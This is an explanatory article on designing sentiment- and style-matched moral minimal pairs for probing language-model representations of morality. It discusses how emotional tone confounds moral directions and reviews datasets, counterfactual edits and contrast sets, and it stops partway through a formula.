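# Sentiment- and style-matched minimal pairs for contrasting moral and immoral text

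## What is a matched moral minimal pair, and why match?

A matched moral minimal pair is two short texts that differ in one small edit. The edit changes right conduct to wrong conduct, or the reverse, and keeps everything else the same, including the emotional tone, length, level of language and point of view. Researchers write such pairs to study how language models represent right and wrong. A language model turns every text it processes into long lists of numbers, and researchers compare the numbers for moral and immoral texts to try to find the model's representation of morality. But the comparison picks up any difference between the two groups of texts, and they may differ in more than morality.

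Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026), in *Value Entanglement*, contrasted 48 sentences about good acts with 48 about bad ones. In one of the good sentences, the narrator carries clean water into a war-torn city on foot every night for a month, at the risk of being shot. In one of the bad ones, the narrator sets off a nuclear device in the Mariana Trench to cause a global tsunami and passes it off as a natural disaster. These two sentences differ in moral verdict, but also in topic, scale, motive, outcome and nearly every word. Cho and colleagues subtracted one whole set from the other, without presenting the sentences as pairs. The result tracked human moral ratings of 464 other scenarios and did not track control attributes such as the size of animals or the wetness of weather. However, none of those controls concerns emotional tone, so the checks don't show how much of the result is due to tone.

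The invented sentences "She sold the bicycle she had bought from a neighbour" and "She sold the bicycle she had borrowed from a neighbour" differ by one verb. Selling the borrowed bicycle wrongs the neighbour, while selling the bought one is the seller's own business. Neither verb is warm or harsh, both sentences have ten words, and the same narrator reports both in the same flat voice. Besides the verdict, the only remaining difference is that the neighbour in the second sentence loses a bicycle.

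A pair can be minimal without being matched in sentiment. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, used pairs such as "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman", where one word makes the sentence both immoral and hostile. A second set in the same work keeps the verb and changes the motive, the target or the consequence. For example, a woman lies to her parents to "protect" her younger brother or to "humiliate" him. The contrasting words in this set are milder, but "humiliate" is still not neutral. Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, paired "Comforting a crying child at the playground" with "Mocking a crying child at the playground". The two versions have the same template and number of tokens (the words or pieces of words that a model reads), but one is tender and the other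 is cruel.

A confound is a property that differs along with the moral verdict and could explain a result in its place. The table defines the verdict and four common confounds, and for each it gives an edit to the first bicycle sentence that changes mainly that property.

| Term | Meaning | Example of an edit |
|---|---|---|
| Moral valence | Whether, and how strongly, readers judge the conduct right or wrong | "bought" becomes "borrowed" |
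| Sentiment | How positive or negative the text is in emotional tone | "the bicycle" becomes "the wretched bicycle" |
| Arousal | How emotionally intense the text is, whether pleasant or unpleasant | "the nice bicycle" becomes "the breathtaking bicycle" |
| Register | The level and kind of language, such as formal, colloquial or clinical | "sold the bicycle" becomes "flogged the bike" |
| Framing | How the text presents its content: who narrates, from what point of view, in what surrounding sentence | "She sold" becomes "I sold" |

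An activation is the vector of numbers that a model computes at a given layer and token position. Some researchers read it at the last token of a text, while others average it over all tokens. A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, trained to read a property from activations. A moral direction is a vector in activation space meant to separate moral from immoral text, so that a text's position along it serves as a moral score. Referring to a single moral direction is a simplification, since *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports distinct directions for distinct moral foundations. These foundations are the broad domains, such as care, fairness and loyalty, into which one school of moral psychology divides morality.

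### Three things called emotional tone

Text about wrongdoing tends to be negative, so sentiment is the most obvious confound to remove. But "sentiment" covers several things. In *A Practical Guide to Sentiment Annotation*, Mohammad (2016) observed that people label text inconsistently when asked only whether each sentence is positive, negative or neutral. "The war has created millions of refugees" is difficult to label because it describes a terrible event without any sign of the writer's feelings. A politician's tweet about a rival's past indiscretion is difficult because it can express both a low opinion of the rival and glee at the news. Mohammad's more detailed questionnaire therefore has separate questions about the speaker's emotional state, the speaker's attitude to the thing discussed, and how most people regard that thing.

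For moral pairs, it helps to separate the sentiment of the words, the pleasantness of the event described, and the narrator's attitude or feeling. Each can change without changing the moral verdict. For example, writing "the wretched bicycle" instead of "the bicycle" changes only the sentiment of the words.

An event can be pleasant or unpleasant without anyone's conduct being at issue. In *Negative Before Positive*, Venkatesh (2026) gave three small open models messages from someone who had just been accepted into, or rejected from, a dream PhD program. Relative to a neutral message about the same program, the good and bad news shifted the models' next-word predictions in opposite directions for 69 to 85% of the prompts, depending on the model, where Venkatesh takes 50% as chance. The models evidently respond to good and bad fortune as well as topic, but "accepted" and "rejected" are loaded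 words, so the design changes the wording along with the event.

In *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, Saim and Jiang (2026) varied the narrator's feeling and kept the act fixed. Their narrator buys a purebred puppy instead of adopting one from a shelter, "feeling joy" in one version and "feeling remorse" in the other. In the most sensitive of seven models, positive emotions raised the average rating of moral acceptability by 1.21 points on a seven-point scale and negative ones lowered it by 1.15; ratings from GPT-5.1 and Gemini-3-Flash changed much less. Remorse, though a negative emotion, raised acceptability. This makes it hard to treat a narrator's feelings as morally neutral, since a remorseful narrator has already conceded something about the act.

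A single verb often conveys several kinds of sentiment at once. Rashkin, Singh and Choi (2015), in *Connotation Frames*, pointed out that "x violated y" casts x as an antagonist and y as a victim, and also implies that something bad happened to y and y is distressed. A single sentiment score for the whole sentence doesn't separate these. *A Framework for the Computational Linguistic Analysis of Dehumanization* (2020) gives the example "A violently attacked B", which is extremely negative even though the writer doesn't necessarily feel negatively toward B. Rashkin and colleagues' lexicon scores the writer's view of an attacker at −0.6 and of the person attacked at +0.23.

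So a claim that two texts match in tone is incomplete unless it specifies which sense of "tone" applies. The comforting and mocking versions of the playground scene differ in the warmth of the words and in what happens to the child, and "mocking" probably also conveys the narrator's disapproval. The bicycle sentences differ only in what happens, namely the neighbour's loss. Differences in what happens are the hardest to remove, because many wrongs consist in making someone worse off.

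### How tone enters a moral direction

The commonest recipe for a moral direction is the difference of means. The researcher runs *n* moral texts *m* and *n* immoral texts *w* through the model, records the activation *h* of each at one layer, and subtracts one average from the other:

$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h(m_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h(w_i)$$

For paired texts, this equals the average of the differences within pairs. Anything the two members of a pair share cancels, but any difference that is the same from pair to pair remains at full size, whether it is in morality, cheerfulness or sentence length. In *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, Im and Li (2025) proved that *v* is the single shift that moves the negative examples closest to their positive partners, measured by average squared distance. The theorem is sometimes a reason to prefer this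 method, but it does not show that *v* isolates morality, because the best shift from the immoral texts to the moral ones includes every systematic difference between them.

A two-dimensional example shows how unmatched sentiment distorts a difference-of-means direction. Suppose the first coordinate is moral valence and the second is sentiment, and that moral texts average (1, 1.5) and immoral texts (−1, −1.5). The difference of means is (2, 3), which has length √13 ≈ 3.61, so the unit direction is about (0.55, 0.83), closer to the sentiment axis than to the moral one. A new text's score is the dot product of its coordinates with this direction. With zero as the boundary, a cheerful account of a wrong act, at (−1, +1), scores −0.55 + 0.83 = +0.28 and is classified as moral, while a grim account of a right act, at (+1, −1), scores −0.28 and is classified as immoral.

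With pairs that differ by (2, 0), the unit direction is (1, 0) and the cheerful wrong act correctly scores −1. The error occurs when the sentiment gap in the pairs exceeds the moral gap. Accuracy on the original pairs does not reveal it. The confounded direction separates the average moral and immoral texts in its own pairs by 3.61, compared with 2 for the clean direction on its own pairs, so the confounded direction looks like the better separator.

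Real models show the same effect. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering*, a 2026 paper on controlling image generators, describes an age direction built from prompts such as a young woman and an old man; turning up the age also changed the gender. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) deliberately introduced a confound. For each of ten concepts, they built a direction from examples of which about 90% came from one topic. The resulting direction, a close relative of the difference of means, had a cosine similarity of 0.849 with the topic, where 1 means the same direction and 0 an unrelated one. When they added it to a model's activations to bring out the concept, the output's score fell from 0.565 to 0.306. Deleting the topic component raised the score to 0.583. A moral dataset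 in which nearly every wrong act also sounds unpleasant has a similarly severe skew.

That repair worked because Xenos and colleagues knew the topic direction exactly, as the second coordinate of a toy example. Sentiment is harder to remove. *A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG* (2026) reports a direction for pleasantness in the model Qwen3-4B, but deleting it and retraining a sentiment probe lowered the probe's score only from 0.909 to 0.907 (1 would be perfect). The model represents sentiment in many directions, so a researcher cannot count on subtracting it afterwards and has good reason to control for it in the texts.

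### Matching each pair or balancing the whole set

There are two ways to deal with sentiment gaps in the data. One is to match within each pair, so that every gap is close to zero. The other is to balance the gaps across the whole set. If half the pairs differ by (2, 3) and half by (2, −3), because the wrong act is the cheerful one in the second half, the average is (2, 0) and the difference of means has no sentiment component. Statisticians use this arrangement in observational studies. *One-shot variable-ratio matching with fine balance* (2025) defines "fine balance" as identical distributions of a variable in two groups, with no constraint on individual pairs.

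Balance is easier to achieve because it lets a writer keep natural sentences with strong feelings in them, but it covers only the properties someone thought to balance. In a comparison of Chilean high schools, *Matching for balance, pairing for heterogeneity in an observational study* (2014) first balances the groups of students as a whole and then pairs the students to make the differences within pairs more uniform. More uniform differences make a conclusion less sensitive to unmeasured biases. This argument applies reasonably well to texts.

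A trained probe may need more than balance, because it uses the spread of the activations as well as their averages. Owen and Roediger (2014), in *The sign of the logistic regression coefficient*, show how when each class forms a bell-shaped cloud and both clouds have the same shape. The weights of a logistic regression, the usual linear probe, are then the difference of means multiplied by the inverse of the covariance matrix, which records how the coordinates vary together. Take a balanced set whose means differ by (2, 0), and suppose that within each class the more cheerful texts also tend to describe better conduct, with variances of 1 and a covariance of 0.5. The unit direction becomes (0.89, −0.45), so the probe subtracts cheerfulness. This improves its accuracy on this set, but a very grim description of a wrong act at (−1, −3) now scores +0.45 and is classified as moral.

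*The Geometry of Truth* (2023) describes this tilt for directions that separate true from false statements, and its experiments suggest that the tilt can matter. In one test on a 13-billion-parameter model, adding the difference-of-means direction moved the model's answers 77% of the way from "false" to "true", while adding the logistic regression direction moved them only 13%. The two methods sometimes produce nearly the same direction. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) found average cosine similarities between their directions of 0.98 and 0.99 for compassion in two models, but only 0.80 for honesty in one of the two.

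If pairs are closely matched, the researcher can subtract each pair's average activation from both of its members before training, which leaves almost no variation in sentiment for the probe to use. In a set that is only balanced on average, the sentiment gaps of +3 and −3 within pairs remain after the subtraction.

Combinations of features can also act as shortcuts. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, give a four-item example in which "very good" and "not bad" are positive, and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each individual word occurs equally often in both classes, but a classifier can memorise the two-word phrases and then misclassify "not very good". A moral set with perfectly balanced words may contain similar shortcuts.

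Principal component analysis, another common way to extract a direction, performs worst. Im and Li explain that when it is applied to the differences within pairs, it returns the direction along which those differences vary most. In the balanced set, the moral difference is always 2 while the sentiment difference varies between +3 and −3, so the first component captures only sentiment.

Some methods use one pair at a time, so other pairs can't cancel out an unwanted difference within it. Activation Addition, as *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes it, subtracts the activations of one prompt from those of a single partner and adds the result to the model's activations as it generates text. If the pair differs by (2, 3), the vector is also (2, 3). Activation patching copies the output of one component of the model from the run on one text into the run on its partner,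 and measures how much the answer changes. Liga and colleagues do this for every pair and average the absolute values of the effects. A component that carried only sentiment would shift the answer up in one half of a balanced set and down in the other, and both shifts would add to its average effect.

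## How closely do moral judgment and emotional tone go together in text?

Matching and balancing both require some wrong acts that are at least as pleasant to read about as right ones. Such acts are scarce in the texts psychologists have collected ratings for. Shirai and Watanabe (2024), in *Different judgment frameworks for moral compliance and moral violation*, analysed 389 short episodes, each describing something a person does or experiences. On a Japanese crowdsourcing site, 1,555 people each read 26 episodes and scored them from 1 to 9 on valence (extremely unpleasant to extremely pleasant), arousal, and the morality of the main character (extreme violation to extreme compliance). Across episodes, average morality and average valence correlated at 0.96. Shirai and Watanabe repeated the survey in 2024 with 1,265 raters and found a correlation of 0.95.

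Arousal is much easier to match. Its correlation with morality was −0.16, and immoral episodes as a group were not significantly more arousing than moral ones. But the low correlation understates the relationship, which is curved. Raters found very good and very bad conduct more arousing than conduct in between.

The link between valence and morality nearly disappears when no one's conduct is at issue. The set included pleasant and unpleasant events without moral content, such as good and bad luck. Their average valence differed by 3.45 points (6.88 and 3.43), but their average morality differed by only 0.84 (5.83 and 4.99). Unpleasantness alone seems to do little to make raters condemn someone. A researcher can therefore match a wrong with an equally unpleasant misfortune. The misfortunes scored between 2.64 and 4.13 in valence, and every type of violation except harm reaches that range.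 But such a pair contrasts wrong with neutral, while most moral directions are meant to separate wrong from right.

### How much room there is for matching

The ranges of pleasantness show better than the correlation whether a right act and a wrong one can be equally pleasant. Shirai and Watanabe's episodes, about 30 moral and 30 immoral, cover five moral foundations. For each foundation, the table compares the least pleasant moral episode with the most pleasant immoral one. If the gap is positive, no pair within that foundation can match.

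| Moral and immoral episodes | Least pleasant moral episode | Most pleasant immoral episode | Gap | Gap in the 2024 repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care and harm | 6.18 | 2.63 | 3.55 | 2.96 |
| Fairness and unfairness | 5.02 | 4.65 | 0.37 | 1.34 |
| Respect and contempt for authority | 4.99 | 3.97 | 1.02 | 0.81 |
| Loyalty and betrayal | 4.66 | 5.17 | −0.51 | −0.16 |
| Purity and impurity | 5.30 | 4.04 | 1.26 | 1.18 |

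Care and harm differ the most in emotional tone, which is a problem for sentiment matching because helping and hurting are the first examples that come to mind. Liga and colleagues' pair about comforting or mocking a crying child is one such example.

Betrayal is the only type of violation whose pleasantness ratings overlap with those of any moral type. The most pleasant betrayal scored 5.17, above the least pleasant episodes of loyalty (4.66), respect for authority (4.99) and fairness (5.02), but below those of purity and care. The same three overlaps appeared in the repeat. Few episodes fall in this range. Betrayals averaged 2.94 with a standard deviation of 0.99, so an episode at 4.66 is 1.7 standard deviations above the average. If the ratings follow a bell curve, only one or two of the 30 betrayals score that high.

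Matching in this band also selects weak moral cases, because the band surrounds 5, the midpoint of the scale. The published averages, standard deviations and correlation give the straight line that best predicts morality from valence:

$$\text{morality} \approx 5.03 + 0.92 \times (\text{valence} - 4.84)$$

For valences between 4.66 and 5.17, the line predicts a morality of 4.9 to 5.3, with a typical error of about 0.6. Two episodes matched in that range would probably differ by about one point in morality, while the average care and harm episodes differ by 5.58. The moral episode would still score higher, since no betrayal scored above 5.22 on morality and no episode of loyalty, respect or fairness scored below 5.43. But raters found the betrayal that scored 5.22 slightly more moral than immoral. Matching these episodes on pleasantness therefore removes most of the moral contrast.

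### Why the ratings may overstate the problem

One of the two authors wrote the episodes, and wrote them as clear cases. Care episodes had to include keywords about protecting or helping others, and harm episodes had to describe someone hurting another person physically or mentally. Clear cases inflate a correlation because they leave the middle of both scales nearly empty. Based on the published averages and standard deviations for the 300 moral and immoral episodes, the distance between the two groups would by itself produce a correlation of about 0.89, even if valence and morality were unrelated within each group. The author also wasn't trying to write pleasant betrayals or grim acts of care, so the narrow overlap doesn't show how much overlap a careful writer could produce.

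The ratings also concern the event, not the wording, so the correlation of 0.96 limits how well two events can match but does not restrict the choice of words. People seem able to separate their moral judgments from the feelings a text expresses. In Saim and Jiang's study, joyful and remorseful narrators did not systematically shift human annotators' moral ratings.

Finally, each person gave all the ratings for an episode together, so a low pleasantness score may have pulled down the morality score. Averaging over many raters also hides any disagreement between them.

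### Pictures and single words

Crone, Bode and colleagues avoided some of these problems in *The Socio-Moral Image Database (SMID)* (2018). They asked 476 people to search the internet for photographs illustrating concepts such as theft or generosity, and added a few hundred of their own. A further 2,716 people rated the 2,941 photographs that passed screening. Each rater scored a whole batch on one scale before starting the next, which makes it harder for one rating to influence another.

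Even so, the database does not cover every combination of valence, arousal and morality. Crone and colleagues note that affective picture sets have repeatedly had this problem, for instance because calm negative pictures are hard to find. They planned to add more emotionally loaded but morally neutral pictures so that researchers could contrast emotional with moral valence.

They also warn that a correlation between averages need not hold for individuals. Pictures' relevance to care and to fairness had a correlation of 0.58 across pictures, but the average correlation within individual raters was 0.32, and for 11% of raters it was negative. The same caution applies to Shirai and Watanabe's correlation of 0.96.

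Photographs may also make the separation look harder than it is in text. A photograph can easily show one person punching another, but to show infidelity it has to convey who is married to whom. In text, one word such as "borrowed" can establish the relationship that makes an act wrong. Among the immoral pictures, violations of loyalty, fairness and authority are less well represented than those of care and purity. Betrayal, a violation of loyalty, was the only violation to overlap with good conduct in Shirai and Watanabe's episodes, so the picture set has few examples of the most promising type.

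Studies of single words also find that moral and emotional ratings go together. For *Emotion-Driven Moral Evaluation* (Lin, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), 31 students rated 230 Chinese words on separate nine-point scales for moral valence and emotional valence. The researchers kept 48 moral and 48 immoral words and sorted them into three levels of moral strength and three of emotional strength. No word combined low moral strength with high emotional strength, or the reverse, but some words of medium moral strength had low or high emotional strength.

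Lin and colleagues report that their moral and immoral words did not differ significantly in emotional intensity, which they define as distance from the neutral point of the scale. A warm word and an equally harsh one therefore have the same intensity. This is a sensible control for their experiment on reaction times, but it does not remove the difference between positive and negative tone, so a match in emotional intensity is not evidence that two sets of words match in sentiment.

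Zhai, Guo and Lu (2018), in *A Dual Mechanism of Cognition and Emotion in Processing Moral-Vertical Metaphors*, held emotional valence constant, but only among moral words or among immoral ones. On a morality scale from −4 to 4, one group of eight Chinese words, including those for "integrity" and "honesty", averaged 2.89. Another eight, including those for "thrifty" and "diligence", averaged 1.88, with no significant difference in valence between the groups. The researchers made similar groups of immoral words. They could not match a moral word with an immoral one, because they kept only words that scored above 1 for both morality and valence or below −1 for both. Their result suggests that moral judgments can differ in strength by about a point while tone stays roughly the same, although with eight words in a group, a statistical test could easily miss a small difference in tone.

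*Language Nativeness Modulates Physiological Responses to Moral vs. Immoral Concepts* directly matches 46 moral words with 46 immoral words in English, and does the same in Chinese. Three linguists approved the selection. The moral and immoral words match in arousal, frequency, length and familiarity, but the moral words are still significantly more positive. That difference is hard to avoid when one list includes "kindness" and the other includes "murder".

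### Moral Stories: one goal, two actions

Two datasets from 2020 contain moral and immoral texts that people wrote as pairs, and they give an idea of how well ordinary writers match such texts. *Moral Stories* (Emelin, Le Bras and colleagues, 2020) contains 12,000 seven-sentence stories from 130 crowdworkers. The first three sentences of each story give a norm, a situation and a character's intention. The story then splits into two branches, each with one sentence for the character's action and one for its consequence. The character fulfils the same intention in both branches, but observes the norm in one and violates it in the other.

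This design removes many of the differences found in unpaired sets, since both actions share a character, a setting and a goal. Emelin and colleagues also told the writers to avoid morally charged words such as "assaulted" or "steal" when describing the actions. Moral and immoral actions are nearly the same length on average, at 15.06 and 14.99 tokens. *Histoires Morales* (2025), which presents a French counterpart of the dataset, gives averages of 17.26 and 17.49 for the English actions with a newer tokenizer. The two actions in a given story may still differ in length.

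The published examples vary widely in tone. In one, a police interrogator either treats a suspect with respect or has him waterboarded. In another, an office worker who wants to eat at his desk buys either a salad or a curry. The second pair is emotionally calm, but buying the curry is inconsiderate only because the office is open-plan and the food smells strong. A researcher who uses only the action sentences from such a story loses the moral contrast.

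To see how much a classifier could gain from superficial cues, Emelin and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, to label individual actions as moral or immoral. They divided the stories into training and test sets in three ways:

- **Norm distance.** The test stories have the norms least like any others in the dataset.
- **Lexical bias.** The researchers listed the 100 words most typical of either moral or immoral actions and counted how many of them each story's two actions contained. Stories with the fewest went into the test set. The average was 2.63 in training and zero in the test.
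- **Minimal pairs.** The researchers measured the edit distance between a story's two actions, meaning the number of insertions, deletions, substitutions and swaps needed to turn one into the other. The most similar pairs went into the test set. The average distance was 0.46 in the test and 0.85 in training, evidently as a proportion of text length.

The table gives the accuracy on each test set, where guessing would score 50%.

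| What the classifier receives | Norm distance | Lexical bias | Minimal pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action alone | 84% | 79% | 80% |
| Action and norm | 92% | 88% | 87% |
| Action, norm, situation and intention | 93% | 92% | 90% |
| All of these and the consequence | 99% | 99% | 99% |

For actions alone, accuracy falls by five points on the lexical-bias test and by four on the minimal-pairs test. The classifier had evidently relied partly on typical words, despite the instruction to avoid charged words. The remaining accuracy of 79 or 80% may reflect moral knowledge or tone, since neither split controls for tone. A story can avoid all 100 listed words and still contrast a kind act with a cruel one. The "minimal pairs" are also far from minimal in the sense used here, because a distance of 0.46 means that nearly half of the text has changed.

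The last row of the table shows the effect of sentiment more directly. Writers tended to give moral actions happy consequences and immoral actions unhappy ones, so the classifier could label an action by the sentiment of what followed. Accuracy stayed at 98 to 99% when the consequence was the only context. Emelin and colleagues remark that this pattern arose without prompting and is mostly true to life. The same coupling appears in the episode ratings, and it is a good reason to leave the consequence sentences out of any matched set.

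### ETHICS: small edits, several kinds of label

*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced ETHICS, a benchmark with more than 130,000 examples in five parts: justice, virtue, deontology (duties), utilitarianism and commonsense morality. For most parts, crowdworkers wrote similar texts with different labels at the same time. In three tasks, the researchers also required a small edit distance between neighbouring texts.

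Some of the results are close to what a matched set needs. In one pair from the virtue part, Eric sees a man running towards the elevator and either holds the door with his foot or presses the button to close it. In another, a woman who has received too much change either returns it or knowingly leaves with it. All four sentences are calmly worded.

Other parts are less suitable because their labels do not contrast right with wrong. In the short commonsense scenarios, one member of a pair is clearly wrong and the other is only "not clearly wrong", so it may be morally neutral. More than half of the commonsense scenarios are longer Reddit posts, which are not paired. In the utilitarianism part, workers ranked scenarios by how pleasant they would be for the person in them, so a direction computed from those rankings would represent pleasantness rather than morality.

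In the task on desert, or what people deserve, tone can follow the label even when the edits are small. Saim and Jiang reproduce a group of four claims in which the speaker feels justified in expecting her boyfriend to take her to dinner. Her reason is reasonable when it is their anniversary or her birthday, and unreasonable when his brother has died or she has cheated on him. Only the reason changes, but both reasonable versions mention a celebration and both unreasonable ones mention something painful, which in the brother's case involves no wrongdoing. A classifier for pleasant events would label all four correctly. When Saim and Jiang added the same emotion word to all four claims in such groups, some models reversed the order of the reasonable and unreasonable claims in up to 20% of cases. Using these scenarios to find parts of a model that respond to morality, such as attention heads,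 introduces the same confound.

Hendrycks and colleagues described the commonsense task as a difficult variation of sentiment prediction, in which a model predicts how people would react to an act instead of classifying a reaction already expressed. They also found that BERT, a language model from 2018, gave a 37% probability of wrongdoing when the narrator "advised" a woman to be sterilised "to improve the gene pool", and 63% when the narrator "commanded" it. This difference may not be due to tone alone, because commanding someone is also a worse act than advising them. In another version of the sentence, changing the woman's name from Lauren to Ruth lowered the probability from 55% to 46%, although the name makes no moral difference.

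To make cues less useful, Hendrycks and colleagues built a "hard" test set. They repeatedly trained two small language models on 80% of the examples, tested them on the rest, and kept the examples with the largest errors. On commonsense scenarios, a classifier that averages word vectors and ignores word order scored 62.9% on the normal test and 44.0% on the hard one. RoBERTa fell from 90.4% to 63.4%. The classifier's normal score shows that vocabulary alone predicts some of the labels. Its hard score is below the 50% expected from guessing, which shows that the filter favoured examples in which the usual cues point to the wrong label. The hard set is therefore not a matched set either.

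These scores are now out of date. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) reports up to 96% on the commonsense part for a seven-billion-parameter model that received no human labels, and *JETHICS* (2025) reports more than 90% for GPT-4o on the commonsense part of a similar Japanese benchmark. Models can now tell the labels apart, but these results do not show whether they do so by the morality of the act, its tone or both.

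## What do counterfactually augmented data and contrast sets show about minimal edits?

Researchers working with simpler labels, such as whether a film review is positive, have also struggled to tell which cues a model uses, and they addressed this by editing texts. Counterfactually augmented data consist of a dataset plus copies of its texts, minimally edited to change the label. A contrast set is a small group of expert-edited variants of one test item. Work with both shows which cues small edits remove and which they leave in or add.

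### Editing a text until its label changes

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference That Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, hired workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to edit documents instead of labelling them. One task was sentiment analysis of film reviews from the website IMDb. Each worker received a positive or negative review and had to revise it so that:

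- the opposite label applied;
- the text stayed coherent;
- nothing changed unnecessarily.

Two workers revised each of 2,500 reviews. The researchers read every revision, rejected about 2%, and kept 2,440 reviews, each paired with one revision.

Some editors replaced adjectives, and others changed "3 stars out of 10" to "8 stars out of 10" or added sarcastic quotation marks. Two editors of the same review often changed different words. Of the positions that either editor changed, both changed only 25.5%, and even in reviews of up to 50 tokens they shared only 41.6%. So asking for a minimal edit does not determine which edit a writer makes. Writers can change the label of most texts in several ways, and a dataset with one revision per text records only one of them.

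The other task was natural language inference, in which a classifier decides whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. For example, the premise "Students are inside of a lecture hall" entails the hypothesis "Students are indoors", and a worker changed the hypothesis to "Students are on the soccer field" to produce a contradiction. Some workers revised only the hypothesis, and others only the premise. Three other workers checked each new label.

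Kaushik and colleagues then trained classifiers on original reviews and tested them on revised ones, and vice versa. The table shows the accuracy of BERT and of a linear classifier that uses only word frequencies.

| Training reviews | Linear, original test | Linear, revised test | BERT, original test | BERT, revised test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 original | 80.0% | 51.0% | 87.4% | 82.2% |
| 1,700 revised | 58.3% | 91.2% | 80.4% | 90.8% |
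| 3,400 original | 85.1% | 54.3% | 90.2% | 86.1% |
| 1,700 of each | 83.7% | 87.3% | 88.5% | 95.1% |

The linear classifier trained on original reviews did no better than guessing on revised ones. It had learned, among other things, that "horror" indicates a negative review and "romantic" a positive one. Editors left such words alone because the words express no opinion, so a horror film's review kept the word "horror" after it became positive. In the combined set, these words appear with both labels and no longer help predict the label. Training on the combined set lowers accuracy on original reviews by one or two points, compared with training on the same number of original reviews. On reviews from other sources, the combined set usually did better. For example, BERT's accuracy rose from 80.0% to 85.1% on Amazon reviews.

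The main argument for minimal edits in moral data is that whatever an editor leaves alone occurs equally often with both labels, including cues that nobody thought of. This doesn't hold for the words the editor changes. Changing "She greeted the woman" to "She betrayed the woman" satisfies all three instructions, but it changes the tone along with the verdict. Editors of moral texts therefore need a further instruction to keep the tone the same.

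### One sentence with every label

A classifier can often label an inference pair from the hypothesis alone, even though the label describes how two sentences relate. This is possible because the crowdworkers who write hypotheses fall into habits that leave artifacts, or unintended regularities that predict the label. In SNLI, the dataset that Kaushik and colleagues edited, the words "sleeping" and "cat" almost never appear in entailment examples.

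Kaushik and colleagues trained a small neural network on hypotheses alone. After training on 500,000 original examples, it labelled 69.0% of the original test set correctly. After training on 8,300 examples that included the revised pairs, it labelled only 44.0% correctly, where always choosing the most common label would score 34.7%. Part of this 25-point drop came from the smaller training set. The network scored 60.2% when trained on 8,300 original examples, so about 16 points of the drop are due to the edits.

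The drop results from the design, in which each original pair has four revised versions, two with a new premise and two with a new hypothesis. The original hypothesis therefore appears three times, each time with a different premise and a different label, so its wording cannot predict the correct label.

A writer of moral pairs can use the same design by putting the edit in an earlier sentence. "She sold the bicycle" can follow either "She had bought it from a neighbour" or "She had borrowed it from a neighbour". The sentence about the sale then appears in both the moral and the immoral text, so a classifier that reads only that sentence can do no better than guess. The earlier sentence may still contain cues, so it needs a separate check.

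### Traces of the editor

Editing can also introduce artifacts. Kaushik and colleagues worried that a model might recognise revised texts and treat them differently, so they trained classifiers to tell revised from original. On film reviews, where guessing would score 50%, a linear classifier reached 67.4% and BERT 77.3%. On the inference pairs, BERT scored 64.8% for revised premises and 69.7% for revised hypotheses, close to the 66.7% it would get by always answering "revised".

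These traces do not predict a review's label, because the workers edited reviews in both directions. If every right act in a moral set were an original and every wrong act an edit, the traces would appear only in the wrong acts, and a probe could score well by detecting slightly awkward sentences. Starting half of the pairs from the wrong act breaks this link, provided that edits in the two directions leave similar traces.

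### Contrast sets

Edited texts can also serve purely as tests. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) recommends that a dataset's creators make small edits to items from its test set, usually changing the correct answer. For example, a true caption about two dogs becomes false when "two" becomes "three" or the dogs become cats. The creators should not look at any model's answers while editing, since that would tailor the edits to that model's weaknesses.

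Formally, a contrast set for an item *x* is a sample of nearby items *x′* with their correct labels *y′*:

$$C(x) \subset \{(x', y') : d(x, x') < \varepsilon\}$$

Here *d* is a measure of distance between texts and *ε* is a small limit. In practice, Gardner and colleagues relied on expert judgment to decide what counts as near. The reported contrast consistency is the percentage of sets in which a model labels every item correctly, including the original.

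They built contrast sets for ten datasets and tested a strong model of the time on each. The table shows three of them. The IMDb and BoolQ scores are accuracies, and the DROP scores are F1, which gives partial credit for partly correct answers.

| Dataset | Task | Original test | Contrast sets | Contrast consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | Sentiment of film reviews | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
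| BoolQ | Yes/no questions about a passage | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| DROP | Questions that need counting, sorting or arithmetic | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |

The edited IMDb reviews were not harder for people. Researchers who had not written the edits scored 94.3% on a sample of originals and 93.9% on a sample of edited versions. But on a different reading task, human scores fell from 95.2 on the originals to 88.4 on the edited versions, so some edits make items harder.

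Contrast consistency is useful for moral pairs because it penalises a classifier that overlooks the edit. If a probe detects only emotional tone and the two texts in each pair match exactly in tone, the probe will give both texts the same label and get one right. Its accuracy will then be 50% and its consistency zero. Random guessing would also have 50% accuracy, but its consistency would be 25%.

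A high score is harder to interpret because, according to Gardner and colleagues, contrast sets have only negative predictive power. They can reveal that a model's decision boundary is wrong, but they can't confirm that it is correct, because no one can write every nearby text. Gardner and colleagues also kept edited items out of the training data, since these could give a model new shortcuts. If a researcher trains a probe on pairs in which the moral difference always depends on ownership and tests it on more such pairs, high consistency may mean only that the probe detects ownership.

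### When every edit changes the same thing

Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, analysed this problem with a simple model. A text consists of robust features *x<sub>r</sub>*, which relate to the label in the same way everywhere, and spurious features *x<sub>s</sub>*, whose relation to the label can change from one dataset to another. The label *y* is +1 or −1, and both kinds of feature vary around an average that depends on it:

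$$x_r \sim \mathcal{N}(y\mu_r,\ \sigma_r^2 I), \qquad x_s \sim \mathcal{N}(y\mu_s,\ \sigma_s^2 I)$$

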